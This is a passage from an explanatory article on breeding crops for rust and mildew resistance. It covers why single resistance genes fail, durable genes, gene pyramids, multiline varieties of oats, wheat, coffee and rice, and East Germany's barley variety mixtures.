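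The Victoria blight fungus makes a toxin called victorin, and breeders never managed to separate sensitivity to victorin from crown rust resistance. Later work on thale cress, a small laboratory plant, suggests why. In thale cress, victorin activates a type of resistance protein that normally detects pathogens, and the plant's defenses then kill its cells. This cell death stops a rust but helps the Victoria blight fungus, which feeds on dead tissue.

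This failure came from a blight fungus, not from selection of a virulent rust race. The fungus was so rare that an ordinary variety trial would not have exposed the weakness, and farmers had planted the susceptible oats across most of a state before anyone knew. They then switched to Bond-derived oats all at once, which ended the blight but created the conditions for the epidemic of 1953.

### Race 15B of wheat stem rust

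Resistance also failed in wheat in the same years. *The inheritance of resistance to race 15B of stem rust* cites the American pathologist E. C. Stakman, who wrote that the race had been known on barberry since 1939 but was not abundant until 1950, when it became prevalent on bread wheats and durums (the hard wheats used for pasta) that had been resistant. Time's *Race 15B* reported that it came after resistant varieties had kept American fields almost clear of rust for 15 years. It attacked every commercial variety and destroyed 10 million bushels of durum in one summer. Epidemics followed on the Canadian prairies from 1953 to 1955.

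The race had therefore existed for at least eleven years before it caused an epidemic. The resistant wheats had suppressed competing races, so once the weather was favorable, this race could infect most of the crop with little competition.

### Why wide planting makes a gene fail

The pathogen on a region's crop produces so many spores that a few are likely to be virulent against any given resistance gene. Where nobody plants the gene, those spores have no advantage and their descendants stay rare. Planting the gene gives them an advantage, and its size depends on the area planted.

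Suppose a share *a* of a region's crop carries the gene, spores scatter evenly over the region, and the races are otherwise equal. A virulent spore can infect any plant it lands on, while an avirulent one can infect only the remaining share, 1 − *a*. The ratio of virulent to avirulent rust therefore grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*) each generation. The table starts with one virulent spore in a million.

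| Share of crop with the gene | Growth of the ratio per generation | Generations until half the rust is virulent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 times | 131 |
| 50% | 2 times | 20 |
| 90% | 10 times | 6 |
| 98% | 50 times | 4 |

With six generations in a season, the gene would last about 22 seasons on a tenth of the crop and one season on nine tenths. Actual race shifts in the American oat belt took a year or more, partly because stem rust dies out north of central Texas each winter. A race selected in Iowa has to spread back south in the fall and land on plants it can infect.

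Wind can then spread one successful clone of the pathogen to all the downwind crops that carry the same resistance gene. Farmers abandon the failed variety at the same time, and most choose the same replacement, so the next gene is also planted over a very large area from the start.

The calculation also assumes that virulence does not make the fungus less fit. If it does, a failed resistance gene might become effective again after some years out of use. Carson (2009), in *Crown Rust Development and Selection for Virulence in Puccinia coronata*, reviews mixed evidence. In one greenhouse experiment, virulence to certain genes declined over ten generations on a fully susceptible oat. In the field, however, American crown rust carries many kinds of virulence it does not currently need, and the average number it carries keeps rising.

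According to Carson, an oat variety's resistance to crown rust often lasts five years or less. Virulence to most of the resistance genes that breeders took from cultivated oats is now nearly universal in North America. Breeders then turned to genes from a wild oat, *Avena sterilis*, but many of those have failed too. They are now trying another species, *Avena strigosa*, whose chromosomes pair poorly with those of the crop. Some genes fail before any farmer plants them. Browning reports that his group found a race that could overcome an *Avena sterilis* gene while they were still building it into a breeding line.

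Crown rust also benefits from buckthorn, the shrub on which it reproduces sexually. Browning wrote in 1969 that eradication had made buckthorn unimportant in Iowa except perhaps locally, but forty years later Carson described it as common across the north-central states, often close to oat fields.

### Durable resistance

Around 1980 the British plant pathologist Roy Johnson, who worked on yellow rust of wheat, defined durable resistance in the way most breeders now use. Resistance is durable if it stays effective while farmers grow the variety carrying it widely and for a long time in places where the disease does well. Johnson deliberately left the number of genes and how they work out of the definition, and he did not mean that durable resistance would last forever.

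By this definition, nobody can certify a new gene as durable. A greenhouse test exposes the gene to a few dozen or a few hundred strains, and a field trial exposes it to whichever strains blow in. Neither exposes it to nearly as many spores as planting on millions of hectares does, and neither selects for virulence year after year. The type of resistance is also an unreliable guide. Browning recounts that breeders once hoped certain oats, resistant only as adult plants, would withstand every race of crown rust, but the resistance depended on the race. Even a gene with a long record can fail. *Sr31* protected wheat on several continents for decades until a race found in Uganda overcame it.

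A few genes have passed Johnson's test. One is *mlo*, which protects barley against powdery mildew. German researchers produced it in the 1940s by treating barley with X-rays, and others later found it in old Ethiopian barleys. European farmers have grown varieties with it since 1979. It is a broken copy of the normal gene *Mlo*, and a plant needs two broken copies to be resistant. The mildew fungus apparently needs the normal protein to get through the cell wall. A plant without this protein thickens the wall under the spore, and the fungus stops there.

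*mlo* may have lasted because the mildew fungus would need a new way into the cell to overcome it, whereas it can escape an ordinary resistance gene by altering one of its own genes. Researchers have selected mildew strains in the laboratory that partly infect *mlo* barley, but such strains have not taken over in the field. Early *mlo* varieties developed dead spots on their leaves and yielded a few percent less, and *mlo* barley can suffer more from some other diseases, including ramularia leaf spot.

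*Sr2* gives adult wheat plants partial resistance to stem rust. The American breeder E. S. McFadden transferred it from Yaroslav emmer, an old type of wheat, into bread wheat early in the twentieth century, and Canadian breeders made one of his lines their main source of resistance from 1925. *Sr2* alone does not give enough protection in a bad year, and the varieties descended from McFadden's lines also suffered when race 15B spread. But the gene has continued to slow the disease for about a century, and breeders still combine it with other genes. Researchers have not settled how it works.

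*Lr34*, the partial resistance gene described earlier for leaf rust, also slows yellow rust, stem rust and powdery mildew. In 2009 researchers found that it encodes a transporter, a protein that moves substances across cell membranes. The resistant form differs from the ordinary one in only two places. The gene doesn't seem to work by detecting the fungus, so a fungus probably couldn't overcome it by losing a single molecule. Leaf tips tend to die early in plants that carry the gene, which suggests that the protection comes partly from changes in how the leaf ages.

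Partial resistance also selects more weakly for virulence, because ordinary strains can still reproduce on the plants. The three genes otherwise have little in common, and three successes are too few to generalize from. Breeders can look for resistance that doesn't depend on recognizing one molecule, but only decades of planting would show whether it lasts.

### Gene pyramids and cassettes

Breeders can also try to make ordinary resistance genes last longer by putting several into one plant. Browning credits Watson and Singh, in Australia in 1952, with the idea of releasing two genes together, each effective against every local race. If one spore in a million can overcome a given gene, only one in a trillion can overcome two unrelated genes. A leaf rust pustule can shed 60,000 spores, so a spore that overcomes one gene would appear about once in 17 pustules, and a spore that overcomes both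 about once in 17 million.

That is a large improvement, but a few heavily rusted hectares could carry 17 million pustules. The pyramid therefore works best if little susceptible crop grows nearby. It also fails if farmers grow either gene by itself, because the fungus can then overcome them one at a time. Browning adds that susceptible varieties and wild grasses such as foxtail barley can carry strains that have already overcome one of the genes. American oat breeders in effect did what Watson and Singh warned against, adding each new gene only after the fungus had overcome the last one. By 1965 a single race could overcome six of them.

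Making a pyramid is slow. A breeder crosses two varieties, each with one gene, and looks for offspring with both. If both genes stop the local races, a plant with one gene looks as healthy as a plant with two, so the breeder has to test seedlings with a race that overcomes one gene but not the other, or look for DNA markers that sit close to each gene. Any further cross can separate the genes again. If the breeder crosses a line with five unlinked genes with a variety that has none, only one in 32 of the resulting pure lines will have all five.

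Genetic engineers can avoid the shuffling by joining the genes into one stretch of DNA, called a cassette, which plants inherit as a single unit. Half of the pure lines from the same cross would then have all five. Ming Luo, Michael Ayliffe and colleagues reported in 2021 that they had put a cassette of five stem rust genes into wheat. At least four of the five worked, and the plants were highly resistant both in the field and when tested against aggressive strains from around the world. They also reported a new strain that could overcome several of the genes, and concluded that such stacks would need careful deployment. In potatoes, Marc Ghislain and colleagues (2019) put three late blight genes from wild relatives into varieties grown in East Africa, and the plants resisted the local strains completely in Ugandan field trials. These trials covered small areas for a few seasons, so they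 do not show how long the resistance will last on farms.

The longest practical record comes from stem rust of wheat in North America. Top Crop Manager, a Canadian farming magazine, credits its control on the prairies since 1955 partly to varieties with several resistance genes. Canada and the United States had also been removing barberry since the end of the First World War, which reduced the number of races of the fungus that breeders faced. Olivera et al. (2021) credit both resistant varieties and barberry eradication, so the record does not show how long the gene combinations would have lasted if barberry had remained.

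## Multiline varieties of oats, wheat, coffee and rice

A multiline spreads resistance genes across different plants, whereas a gene pyramid combines them all in each plant. In 1952 Neal Jensen, an oat breeder at Cornell University, argued that breeders should stop looking for the single best oat line and instead release blends of several lines that looked alike and ripened together but had different ancestry. According to the Oat Newsletter's *Dr. Neal F. Jensen Award for Distinguished Service to Oat Improvement* (1977), he was one of the first, and possibly the first, to advocate such varieties.

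Norman Borlaug, then breeding wheat in Mexico, published a more detailed plan in 1959. He wanted to cross one productive variety with many rust-resistant wheats and breed each cross into a line almost identical to the original but with a new resistance gene. Farmers would sow a blend of perhaps 8 to 16 of these lines, all resistant to the races common at the time, while the breeder kept many more in reserve. When a new race attacked one line, the breeder would replace that line in the next seed lot with one from the reserve. A race that could infect one line in ten would threaten only a tenth of the plants. By Leonard's formula, those plants would have a hundredth as much rust after two cycles as they would in a pure stand.

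### Breeding lines that differ in one gene

Borlaug's method depends on backcrossing. Suppose a breeder wants to move a rust resistance gene from a wild oat into a good commercial variety, called the recurrent parent. The first cross gives plants with half their genes from each parent. The breeder crosses these with the recurrent parent again, and each backcross halves the wild oat's average share of the genes. After n backcrosses, the recurrent parent's average share is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹.

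| Backcrosses | Average share of the recurrent parent's genes |
|---|---|
| 0 (first cross) | 50% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 93.8% |
| 4 | 96.9% |
| 5 | 98.4% |
| 6 | 99.2% |

About half the seedlings from each backcross inherit the resistance gene, so the breeder has to infect them with a race that the gene stops and keep the healthy ones. After the last backcross, the plants still have one copy of the gene. The breeder lets them self-pollinate and picks out the quarter of the offspring with two copies, which will breed true.

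The averages in the table apply to the genome as a whole, but genes close to the resistance gene tend to be inherited with it. After six backcrosses, the piece of donor chromosome around the gene still averages about a third of a typical chromosome, and it may include genes that lower yield. At one generation a year, it takes about ten years to complete six backcrosses, self-fertilize the plants and multiply the seed. Greenhouses can shorten this, but the breeder has to do the work for every line in the blend.

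The recurrent parent does not improve while breeders develop a multiline from it. If other breeders raise yields by 1% a year, a multiline that took ten years to make starts out about 10% behind. Carson considers this the main reason the oat multilines disappeared.

### The Iowa oats

Iowa State University turned to multilines after the resistance genes in its oats had failed repeatedly. Its breeders had used resistance from an oat called Landhafer against one race of crown rust, but another race overcame it. In 1957 they learned of race 264, which could attack every source of seedling resistance available to them in cultivated oats and their closest wild relatives. In *Diversity*, Browning (1974) recalls that this "jarred us" into rethinking the whole program. He and the breeder K. J. Frey began making lines that differed in their crown rust resistance genes.

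Crown rust left little time to respond. Browning, Frey and Grindeland (1964), in *Breeding Multiline Oat Varieties for Iowa*, estimated that it grew by up to 50% a day in late June. This is an r of about 0.4, twice the rate in the earlier examples. At that rate, disease in a crop rises from 0.1% to 50% in 17 days.

The first varieties were released eleven years after the work began. Their names give the ripening time and the year, so Multiline M68 was a midseason oat of 1968 and E68 an early one. M69 and E69 followed a year later, and Frey, Browning and Grindeland (1970), in *New Multiline Oats*, called the Iowa varieties the first multiline oats in the world. The recurrent parent of the midseason series was a Clinton-type oat (Oat Newsletter, 1969). Clinton had covered most of Iowa's oat land before the epidemic of 1953, so the breeders were changing the resistance of a plant that farmers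 already knew.

Borlaug required every line to resist every common race, but the Iowa group used lines that each resisted some races and might rust when others arrived, relying on the blend to keep total rust low. Plant pathologists later called Borlaug's approach clean-crop and Iowa's dirty-crop. The Iowa approach can use resistance genes that have already failed when used alone, but the farmer has to accept some rust in the field. A certifying agency usually maintains the lines separately, then blends them and passes the mixture to seed growers, so it can change the recipe in any year. Mundt reports that breeders adjusted some multilines to the races then in circulation, and that some contained 8 to 12 lines.

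In the main Iowa trials, the researchers sowed plots 15 meters square and caught spores downwind from the center of each. Browning reports that the first four multilines grouped with a resistant early variety, well apart from the susceptible oats. He and M. E. McDaniel of Texas A&M University then tested the multilines in isolated half-hectare fields near Corpus Christi, where the rust survives the winter and had four to five months to build up. The oats ranked in the same order as in Iowa.

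These results show that the multilines worked as varieties, but not how much of the benefit came from mixing. Measuring the effect of mixing requires comparing the blend with its lines grown separately. Carson did this from 2004 to 2006 with E77, a later Iowa multiline of ten lines, in a Minnesota nursery where oats grow between hedges of buckthorn. E77 had 31 to 36% less crown rust over the season than the weighted average of its lines, but the three most resistant lines, grown alone, had less rust than the blend.

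Carson thought a reduction of about 30% was too small to help farmers much, but he also regarded the nursery as close to a worst case because the plots were small, many spores came in from the hedges, and most of E77's genes had already failed against the local rust. The reduction might have been larger in a farm field.

Farmers adopted the multilines quickly. Browning wrote in 1974 that Iowa's multiline system had protected more than half a million acres (200,000 hectares) a year for several years, and Carson puts the peak at up to 400,000 hectares. Their use soon declined, and hardly anyone grows them now. Newer pure lines yielded more, and a new resistance gene gave nearly complete protection for its first few years, which probably made the multilines' partial control look poor. Browning and Frey argued that the multilines had also reduced crown rust in Iowa so much that farmers no longer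 felt they needed resistance. Carson notes that oat planting fell sharply in the same period and that Iowa was removing buckthorn, so the multilines may have caused only part of the reduction in rust.

### Wheat in Colombia and India

Colombia released a commercial wheat multiline, Miramar 63, in 1963, before Iowa released its oat multilines. It was a blend of ten lines in equal parts, all descended from backcrosses to one variety and resistant to both yellow rust and stem rust. Within about two years, stem rust had overcome two of the ten. The breeders replaced those two with four from their reserve and released the result as Miramar 65. Borlaug had planned for this kind of repair, and breeders could make it quickly only because they had already bred far more lines than they were using. Colombia was a small wheat producer, though, and the multilines did not become a lasting way of growing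 the crop.

India tried the method on a far more important variety, Kalyan Sona, one of the short wheats that spread across the country in the late 1960s. It came from a cross made in Borlaug's Mexican program. Browning counted 15 million acres (6 million hectares) of Borlaug's semidwarf wheats in India by 1974, and called their wide planting "a calculated gamble of which Dr. Borlaug is well aware." Rust was soon attacking Kalyan Sona. Around 1979 Indian breeders released three multilines based on it, KSML 3, MLKS 11 and KML 7406, each with eight or nine lines.

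None of the Indian multilines based on Kalyan Sona spread far. They had the rust resistance that Kalyan Sona had lost, but they reached farmers about a decade after it, when it was already in decline and farmers could buy newer pure lines that also yielded more.

### Coffee in Colombia

Coffee varieties stay in use much longer than wheat varieties, so the slow breeding of a blend matters less. Coffee rust, a fungal disease that makes the leaves fall, appeared in Brazil in 1970 and spread through South America. Colombian breeders crossed Caturra, a productive but susceptible coffee, with the Timor Hybrid, a natural cross between two coffee species that carries several resistance genes. They selected many similar families from the offspring, mixed their seed and released the blend as the variety Colombia in 1982. Rust reached the country a year later. A successor, Castillo, followed in 2005.

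These families are not near-identical lines in the strict sense, because the breeders did not repeatedly backcross each one to a single parent. Mundt still counts them as multilines and puts their area at 350,000 hectares around 2000. He described the planting as a precaution taken before the disease arrived, although rust had been present since 1983 but had not yet caused a national crisis. He thought it was too early to measure the effect.

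Jacques Avelino and colleagues report in a 2015 review of coffee rust in Latin America that Colombian production from 2008 to 2011 averaged 31% below the 2007 harvest. They blame the fungus, unusual weather and costly fertilizer, which had left many trees poorly fed. Most of the country's coffee was still susceptible to rust, and the damage fell mainly on the farms growing it. The growers' federation then helped farmers replant with Castillo and similar varieties, which came to cover most of the coffee land, and production recovered.

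This is good evidence that the resistant varieties worked, but weaker evidence that blending them helped, because nobody compared the blend on a national scale with one of its families grown alone. Lempira, a Honduran variety with Timor Hybrid ancestry but a narrower genetic base, lost its resistance around 2017 after wide planting. Colombia's blends have held up better so far, although rust now infects some of their families. Growers there can't change the blend from year to year as Iowa could, since a coffee tree usually stays in the ground for years.

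### Blast-resistant rice in Japan

Japanese breeders used multilines to protect varieties that consumers already liked. Sasanishiki, a prized eating rice from Miyagi Prefecture, suffered badly from blast, a fungal disease that attacks the leaves and can stop the grain from filling. Breeders backcrossed several blast resistance genes into it, and in the mid-1990s farmers began growing a blend of the resulting lines as Sasanishiki BL. The blend never covered a large area, partly because growers were giving up Sasanishiki after the cold summer of 1993 ruined much of the crop.

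Koshihikari is Japan's most widely grown rice and dates from the 1950s. In 2005 Niigata Prefecture switched nearly all its Koshihikari, on roughly 100,000 hectares, to blast-resistant lines in a single year. The prefecture blends four lines at a time and changes the mixture every few years to match the races of the blast fungus found in its surveys. Blast has since been lighter than in earlier years and farmers have sprayed less against it, but this comparison does not include untreated fields in the same season.

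Mundt thought multilines were most useful where buyers strongly prefer one variety or uniformity is essential, and Koshihikari meets both conditions. Keeping the same plant for decades is a drawback in oats, where farmers want higher yields, but an advantage in a rice that people buy for its name. The prefecture also controls the seed, so it was able to replace the old variety everywhere at once and can still change the blend.

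### The race that can attack every line

Critics of multilines expected them to select for a complex race, often called a super race, that could infect every line. In a blend of ten lines, a race that infects only one can live on a tenth of the plants. A mutation that lets it infect a second line doubles that share. Each further line adds proportionally less, and going from nine lines to ten adds only 11%, but even that is an advantage if extra virulence doesn't make the fungus less fit in other ways. The race that infects all ten lines then becomes dominant, and the multiline protects the crop no better than a pure stand of a susceptible variety.

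Most mathematical models therefore assume that each unneeded virulence makes the fungus slightly less fit. Ostergaard (1983), in *Predicting Development of Epidemics on Cultivar Mixtures*, worked out what follows. Take n lines in equal shares, and a race that can infect k of them. If spores scatter evenly and leaf area is unlimited, the disease caused by this race grows in the long run at

R = (k/n) × [r − (k − 1)w]

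where r is the rate at which a race with a single virulence grows on a pure stand of its own line, and w is the loss of rate for each further virulence. The first factor is the share of spores that land on a plant they can infect. The table gives R as a fraction of r for a blend of five lines.

| Lines the race can infect | No cost | Cost of 5% of r | Cost of 10% of r | Cost of 20% of r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
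| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.48 | **0.36** |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| 5 | **1.00** | **0.80** | **0.60** | 0.20 |

The race with the highest figure in a column eventually displaces the others. With five lines, the super race wins unless each extra virulence lowers r by at least 12.5%. With ten lines, the threshold drops to about 5.6%, so a complete super race is less likely to take over when there are many lines. The blend can remain useful even after the super race has won. If each extra virulence lowers r by 10%, the super race grows at only 60% of the normal rate because it carries so much unneeded virulence.

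One of Ostergaard's worked examples is a half-and-half mixture of two varieties, with a specialist race on each and a complex race that could infect both. On each variety, the complex race produced a sixth to a fifth fewer spores than the specialist. Its share of infections rose from 17% to 65% in 50 days, yet the mixture still had less than 0.5% as many infections as the average of the two pure stands. The exact figure means little because real leaves run out of room for new infections, but the mixture kept most of its advantage while the complex race was taking over.

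Self-infection favors simpler races. If 30% of spores in the five-line blend land on the plant that produced them, a race with four virulences is as fit as the super race when the fitness penalty for virulence is 10%.

### How much virulence costs the fungus

Mundt considers the evidence that virulence reduces a pathogen's fitness very weak. He cites a review by the Dutch plant breeder J. E. Parlevliet, who compared studies of many pathogens and found no general link between the two. Some avirulence genes help the fungus grow, so losing one of them does harm, but most of those studied have no obvious role in growth. Fungi may also carry spare genes that do the same job.

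Parlevliet suggested that virulence may reduce the fungus's fitness only temporarily. A mutation to virulence often weakens the fungus at first, and later mutations elsewhere in its genome make up the loss. Bacteria that become resistant to antibiotics recover in the same way. If he was right, the loss of fitness protects a multiline only while the fungus is still adapting, and measurements on races that have circulated for decades would miss it.

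Browning cited wild oats in Israel as evidence that mixed populations can live with rust indefinitely. Israeli researchers had found that 29% of the wild plants resisted the most common crown rust race, which he considered enough to protect a diverse stand. But partial resistance and other defenses also helped protect the wild oats. Carson adds that Israeli crown rust often carries more kinds of virulence than the American population. Super races did not dominate in either country, however, which suggests that something limits them.

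In *Selection of Puccinia recondita f. sp. tritici virulence phenotypes in three multilines*, Kolmer (1995) tested the question directly in a greenhouse. He began with leaf rust that had reproduced sexually on meadow rue, its other host plant. This shuffled the virulence genes among different genetic backgrounds, so that no virulence would spread merely because it occurred in a vigorous strain. He then grew the rust for 12 generations on three blends of Thatcher wheat. The first contained five lines, each with a different resistance gene. The second added plain Thatcher in the same proportion as each line, and the third was half plain Thatcher.

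Races that could overcome three of the five genes came to predominate in all three blends. Mundt reports that races overcoming four or five remained a small minority, below the frequency that a mathematical model had predicted. In the table above, a fitness penalty of 20% would favour races that overcome three of five genes, but the experiment does not establish such a penalty. Kolmer (1993), in *Selection in a Heterogeneous Population of Puccinia recondita f. sp. tritici*, had used the same kind of mixed rust population on individual wheat lines. According to Carson, the same three virulences increased on plain Thatcher, where none of them was useful. They were probably linked to genes that made the fungus fitter, so the multiline may have had little effect on the outcome.

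### Other brakes on complex races

Several other factors could slow a super race even if it carries no fixed fitness penalty. The fungus adapts to the variety it grows on, so a race that can infect every variety may not be the best on any of them. This effect should be stronger in a mixture of unrelated varieties than in a multiline, whose lines share nearly all their genes. Crowding can also change which race does best as an epidemic develops. In simulations by Christian Lannou and Mundt, both effects slowed the rise of complex races, but crowding did not stop them from taking over.

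A new complex race starts out rare and can also easily die out by chance over the winter, when few spores survive. Mundt points out that the models he knew of left this out. Spores blowing in from fields of ordinary varieties also dilute the races the multiline has selected, but not if everyone grows the same blend. The environment may also affect which races dominate. In five wheat mixtures grown at two sites over two years, yellow rust races able to attack two of the three varieties often dominated at one site or in one year, but none dominated at both sites in both years.

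A super race might also do less damage than expected. Mundt cites an experiment in which researchers infected an oat multiline with a crown rust race that could overcome all six of the multiline's resistance genes, and the multiline reduced disease as well as before. Dilution can't explain this, because every plant was susceptible to that race. The race may have been a poor competitor, but the evidence is a single test that Mundt cites secondhand.

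The E77 trials suggest the opposite. Late in the 2006 season, 30% of the rust samples from the multiline could infect all ten of its lines. The amount of this rust was also higher than Carson would have predicted from the separate lines. A rising share does not always mean more disease, since in some barley mildew trials complex races gained a larger share of a much smaller total. Virulence also tended to rise in the pure stands in two of the three years, so the blend was not the only cause. The rust in the nursery reproduced sexually on buckthorn every spring, which makes complex races more likely to arise.

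Carson concluded that complex races could build up quickly on a widely planted multiline, and he preferred partial resistance. Mundt expected some increase in complex races but wrote that, after several decades of study, nobody knew how fast it would happen or how much protection would be lost. He recommended that farmers never rely on a single blend across a whole region or for many years in a row.

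## Barley variety mixtures against powdery mildew in East Germany and Western Europe

In the 1980s, East Germany switched nearly all of its spring barley to mixtures of existing varieties to control powdery mildew, a fungus that covers the leaves with white, dusty growth. Using existing varieties avoided the slow breeding that multilines require.

### Why East Germany chose mixtures

Klaus Skadow and Horst Zimmermann, two of the program's scientists, described its origins in *Krankheiten und ihre Bekämpfung* (1987), an issue of the East German plant protection journal *Nachrichtenblatt für den Pflanzenschutz in der DDR*. In the late 1970s, farms grew almost nothing but the varieties Trumpf and Nadja, followed by Lada, Grit and Gerlinde. The varieties in each group shared the same mildew resistance, and new resistance was failing faster and faster. The endpoint of the ten-year yield trend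 in variety trials fell from 8.1 tonnes per hectare in 1979 to 7.4 in 1981, and farm yields slipped too.

The usual alternative was to spray fungicides, but these came from the West, and Wolfe gives their high cost as one of the government's reasons for choosing mixtures. Skadow and Zimmermann add that mildew in England and other Western countries was becoming resistant to fungicides after years of routine spraying. East Germany did not yet have this problem and hoped to avoid it.

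Research on mixtures of malting barley began in East Germany in 1980. Institutes of the agricultural academy, the variety testing office, the state seed enterprise and the brewing industry jointly studied seed production and breeders' rights as well as disease and yield. By 1984 they had decided to introduce mixtures nationwide and determined which ones suited which regions. The state controlled the seed supply, the breweries and most of the farms, so it could change what nearly everyone sowed with a single decision.

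East Germany began full-scale planting of mixtures in 1985, on 135,000 hectares, a third of its spring barley area. The share rose to 46% in 1986 and, according to Mundt, to 92%, or 360,000 hectares, by 1990.

### Four mixtures with overlapping genes

The planners needed mixtures that could be malted for beer. Maltsters soak barley until it sprouts and then dry it. If the varieties in a batch sprout at different speeds, some of the grain is ready before the rest. Wolfe reports that East German breeders avoided this by producing only varieties of high malting quality and matching the varieties within each mixture. Breweries used the grain successfully, and much of the crop went to Western Europe.

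Farmers could choose from three malting mixtures at first and four from 1986. Each contained equal parts of four or five varieties. The table arranges the varieties by their main mildew resistance, using Skadow and Zimmermann's published list. *Mla12* and *Mla13* are ordinary resistance genes, and *mlo* is the durable one described earlier.

| Mixture | *mlo* | *Mla13* | *Mla12* | Other resistance |
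|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ami | Salome | Femina | Nebi | Dorina, Ilka |
| Bemi | Salome | Defra | Nebi, Dera | None |
| Cemi | Salome | Defra | Nebi | Ilka |
| Demi | Salome | Femina | Maresi | Ilka |

Dera carried two genes besides *Mla12*, and Maresi possibly carried an extra one. But every mixture relied on *mlo*, *Mla13* and *Mla12*, and all four contained Salome. A race able to overcome both *Mla* genes could therefore attack about half the plants in Cemi, Bemi or Demi, and two in five in Ami. By Leonard's formula, after three cycles, a race that can infect half the plants causes eight times as much disease on those plants as a race that can infect only a quarter causes on its own.

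Skadow and Zimmermann recognized the problem while the program was still growing. They wrote that each mixture was reasonably diverse, but the mixtures were too much alike. Planners had also assigned the mixtures to particular soil types, which created large areas with uniform resistance. Switching a region from Cemi to Demi would have made little difference to the fungus. Skadow and Zimmermann recommended combining resistances that did not overlap, regularly changing the composition of the mixtures, and rotating them between places and years.

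One of the program's rules did protect new resistance genes. After 1984, farms were to grow newly approved varieties only in mixtures, so that no new gene would cover whole fields by itself. Previously, each new variety had replaced the last one across the country.

The planners designed the mixtures to control mildew, and their effect on other diseases varied. Three of Ami's five varieties were susceptible to yellow rust, so farms in the north were not supposed to grow Ami. Ami, Bemi and Cemi resisted net blotch, a leaf spot disease, less well than the resistant Nebi but better than the susceptible Salome. In one mixture that researchers had designed for mildew control, the number of plants with net blotch was 35% of the average for its varieties grown alone.

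### How much of the decline came from mixing

Accounts of the program report that mildew fell from about 50% to about 10%, but they differ on what the percentages measure. Wolfe, who followed the program closely, describes them as the average national incidence of mildew. Mundt, drawing on earlier papers by Wolfe, describes them as the share of fields with severe mildew and adds that the share of fields sprayed with fungicide fell to about a third of its earlier level. A field can have some mildew without a severe attack, so the two descriptions imply different grain losses.

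Districts were not randomly assigned to mixtures or pure stands, so the comparison is between East Germany before and after it adopted mixtures, and other things changed over the same period. Salome, with its *mlo* resistance, became available in 1982, and yields began to recover before the mixtures were in general use. Defra, Dorina, Femina and Ilka followed from 1984, with resistance to which the fungus had had little exposure. Skadow and Zimmermann also credited good weather and better farming for part of the rise in yields. A quarter of the plants in most mixtures carried *mlo*, and sowing more barley with this resistance would have reduced mildew even without any benefit from mixing.

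Mundt's strongest evidence that mixtures reduced mildew is that mildew did not fall similarly over the same years in neighboring countries that did not use mixtures. Several years of weather unfavorable to mildew are an unlikely explanation, since the weather would have affected the neighbors as well. The comparison does less to rule out an effect of the varieties themselves, because each country grew its own.

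Wolfe's British trials test the effect of mixing better because they compared mixtures with the same varieties grown alone. Skadow and Zimmermann reproduced his 1981 results, which are averages for four three-variety mixtures and for the corresponding pure stands.

| | Leaf area with mildew | Yield (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Pure stands, unsprayed | 19.1% | 4.6 |
| Pure stands, sprayed | 9.2% | 5.1 |
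| Mixtures, unsprayed | 9.9% | 5.1 |
| Mixtures, sprayed | 4.1% | 5.2 |

In these trials, mixing varieties halved mildew and raised yield as much as spraying did. Spraying a mixture added only another 0.1 tonnes, too little to justify spraying for mildew alone. Nationally, mildew fell by more than half. The additional decline may have come from *mlo* and the other new resistance, or from the regional effect of growing mixtures nearly everywhere, but the national figures are not enough to separate these causes.

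Farms did not save as much fungicide as they could have, at least at first. The advantage of a mixture takes several cycles of infection to develop, but by 1987 farmers were increasingly spraying at the first signs of disease, on mixtures and pure stands alike. The official guideline didn't help much, since it advised spraying a mixture at a disease score of 10 and a pure stand at 5 to 10. Skadow and Zimmermann complained that routine spraying was wasting much of the benefit and could endanger its durability. The threefold drop that Mundt reports covers the whole period to 1990, so it happened despite this habit or after it had weakened.

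### What happened to the fungus

Complex races gained a larger share of East Germany's barley mildew during the program. Mundt reports that in small plots, complex races also made up a larger proportion of the mildew in barley mixtures than in pure stands, and that selection for these races was weaker when the varieties were sown in separate rows than when they were fully mixed.

K. M. Chin and Wolfe, who published experiments on this in 1984, distinguished a race's relative frequency, its share of all the mildew in the plot, from its absolute frequency, the amount of it present. The absolute frequency determines the damage. Suppose a pure stand has 1,000 mildew colonies, of which 10% are complex, and a mixture has 200, of which 30% are complex. The complex share is three times as high in the mixture, but the mixture has only 60 complex colonies, against 100 in the pure stand. If mildew in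 East Germany fell to a fifth of its former level, complex races could have increased their share up to fivefold without becoming more abundant.

Chin and Wolfe also found that races able to attack both Hassan and Wing infected each variety less well than more specialized races did.

Some longer studies bear on whether such a handicap lasts. Skadow and Zimmermann cite a five-year study in which Wolfe found no lasting adaptation by mildew in an ordinary mixture. Wolfe (1991), in *Recent developments in using variety mixtures to control powdery mildew of barley*, described another long-term trial with four spring barley varieties and all four possible three-way mixtures of them. The mixtures kept their yield advantage even as the spores arriving from outside became more likely to attack two or more of the varieties. But one variety gradually crowded out the others, so a farmer who resows grain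 from a mixture year after year could lose the diversity without noticing.

Mixtures can also protect a crop after a resistance gene has failed. Braendle, Schaffner and colleagues (1992), in *DNA and virulence variation in a field population of Erysiphe graminis*, studied a Swiss field soon after mildew had overcome *Mla13*, a gene present in all four East German mixtures. Most of the mildew in a mixture containing an *Mla13* variety could infect that variety, but the mixture still had significantly less disease. Finckh and Newton, in *Cereal variety and species mixtures in practice, with emphasis on disease resistance*, consider mixtures one of the most powerful ways to keep using defeated resistance genes.

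The national rise of complex races in East Germany may have had little to do with the mixtures. According to Mundt, the same trend occurred in Czechoslovakia, where farmers did not grow mixtures. This led some researchers to conclude that complex races had migrated into both countries. But the wind in central Europe blows mostly from the west, so spores from East German mixtures could also have reached Czechoslovak fields. The Czechoslovak trend is evidence that complex races could spread widely without local mixtures, but the East German mixtures may still have contributed.

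### The end of the program

East Germany's mixture program ended with reunification in October 1990, although Wolfe writes that the mixtures were still working. Farmers returned to single varieties, many with the same resistance, and used far more fungicide. Wolfe also worried that they had come to depend too heavily on *mlo*.

The return to pure stands is only weak evidence about the mixtures' effect, because farm ownership, markets, seed suppliers and prices changed at the same time. The rise in spraying suggests that farmers thought the new system needed more chemical protection, but fungicides had also become easier to buy. Complex races, which had tended to increase in the mixtures, became less common after large-scale spraying resumed in 1991. The mixtures may have favored these races, or the fungicides may have favored races that already resisted the chemicals, which were not necessarily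 the most complex.

### Denmark's voluntary mixtures

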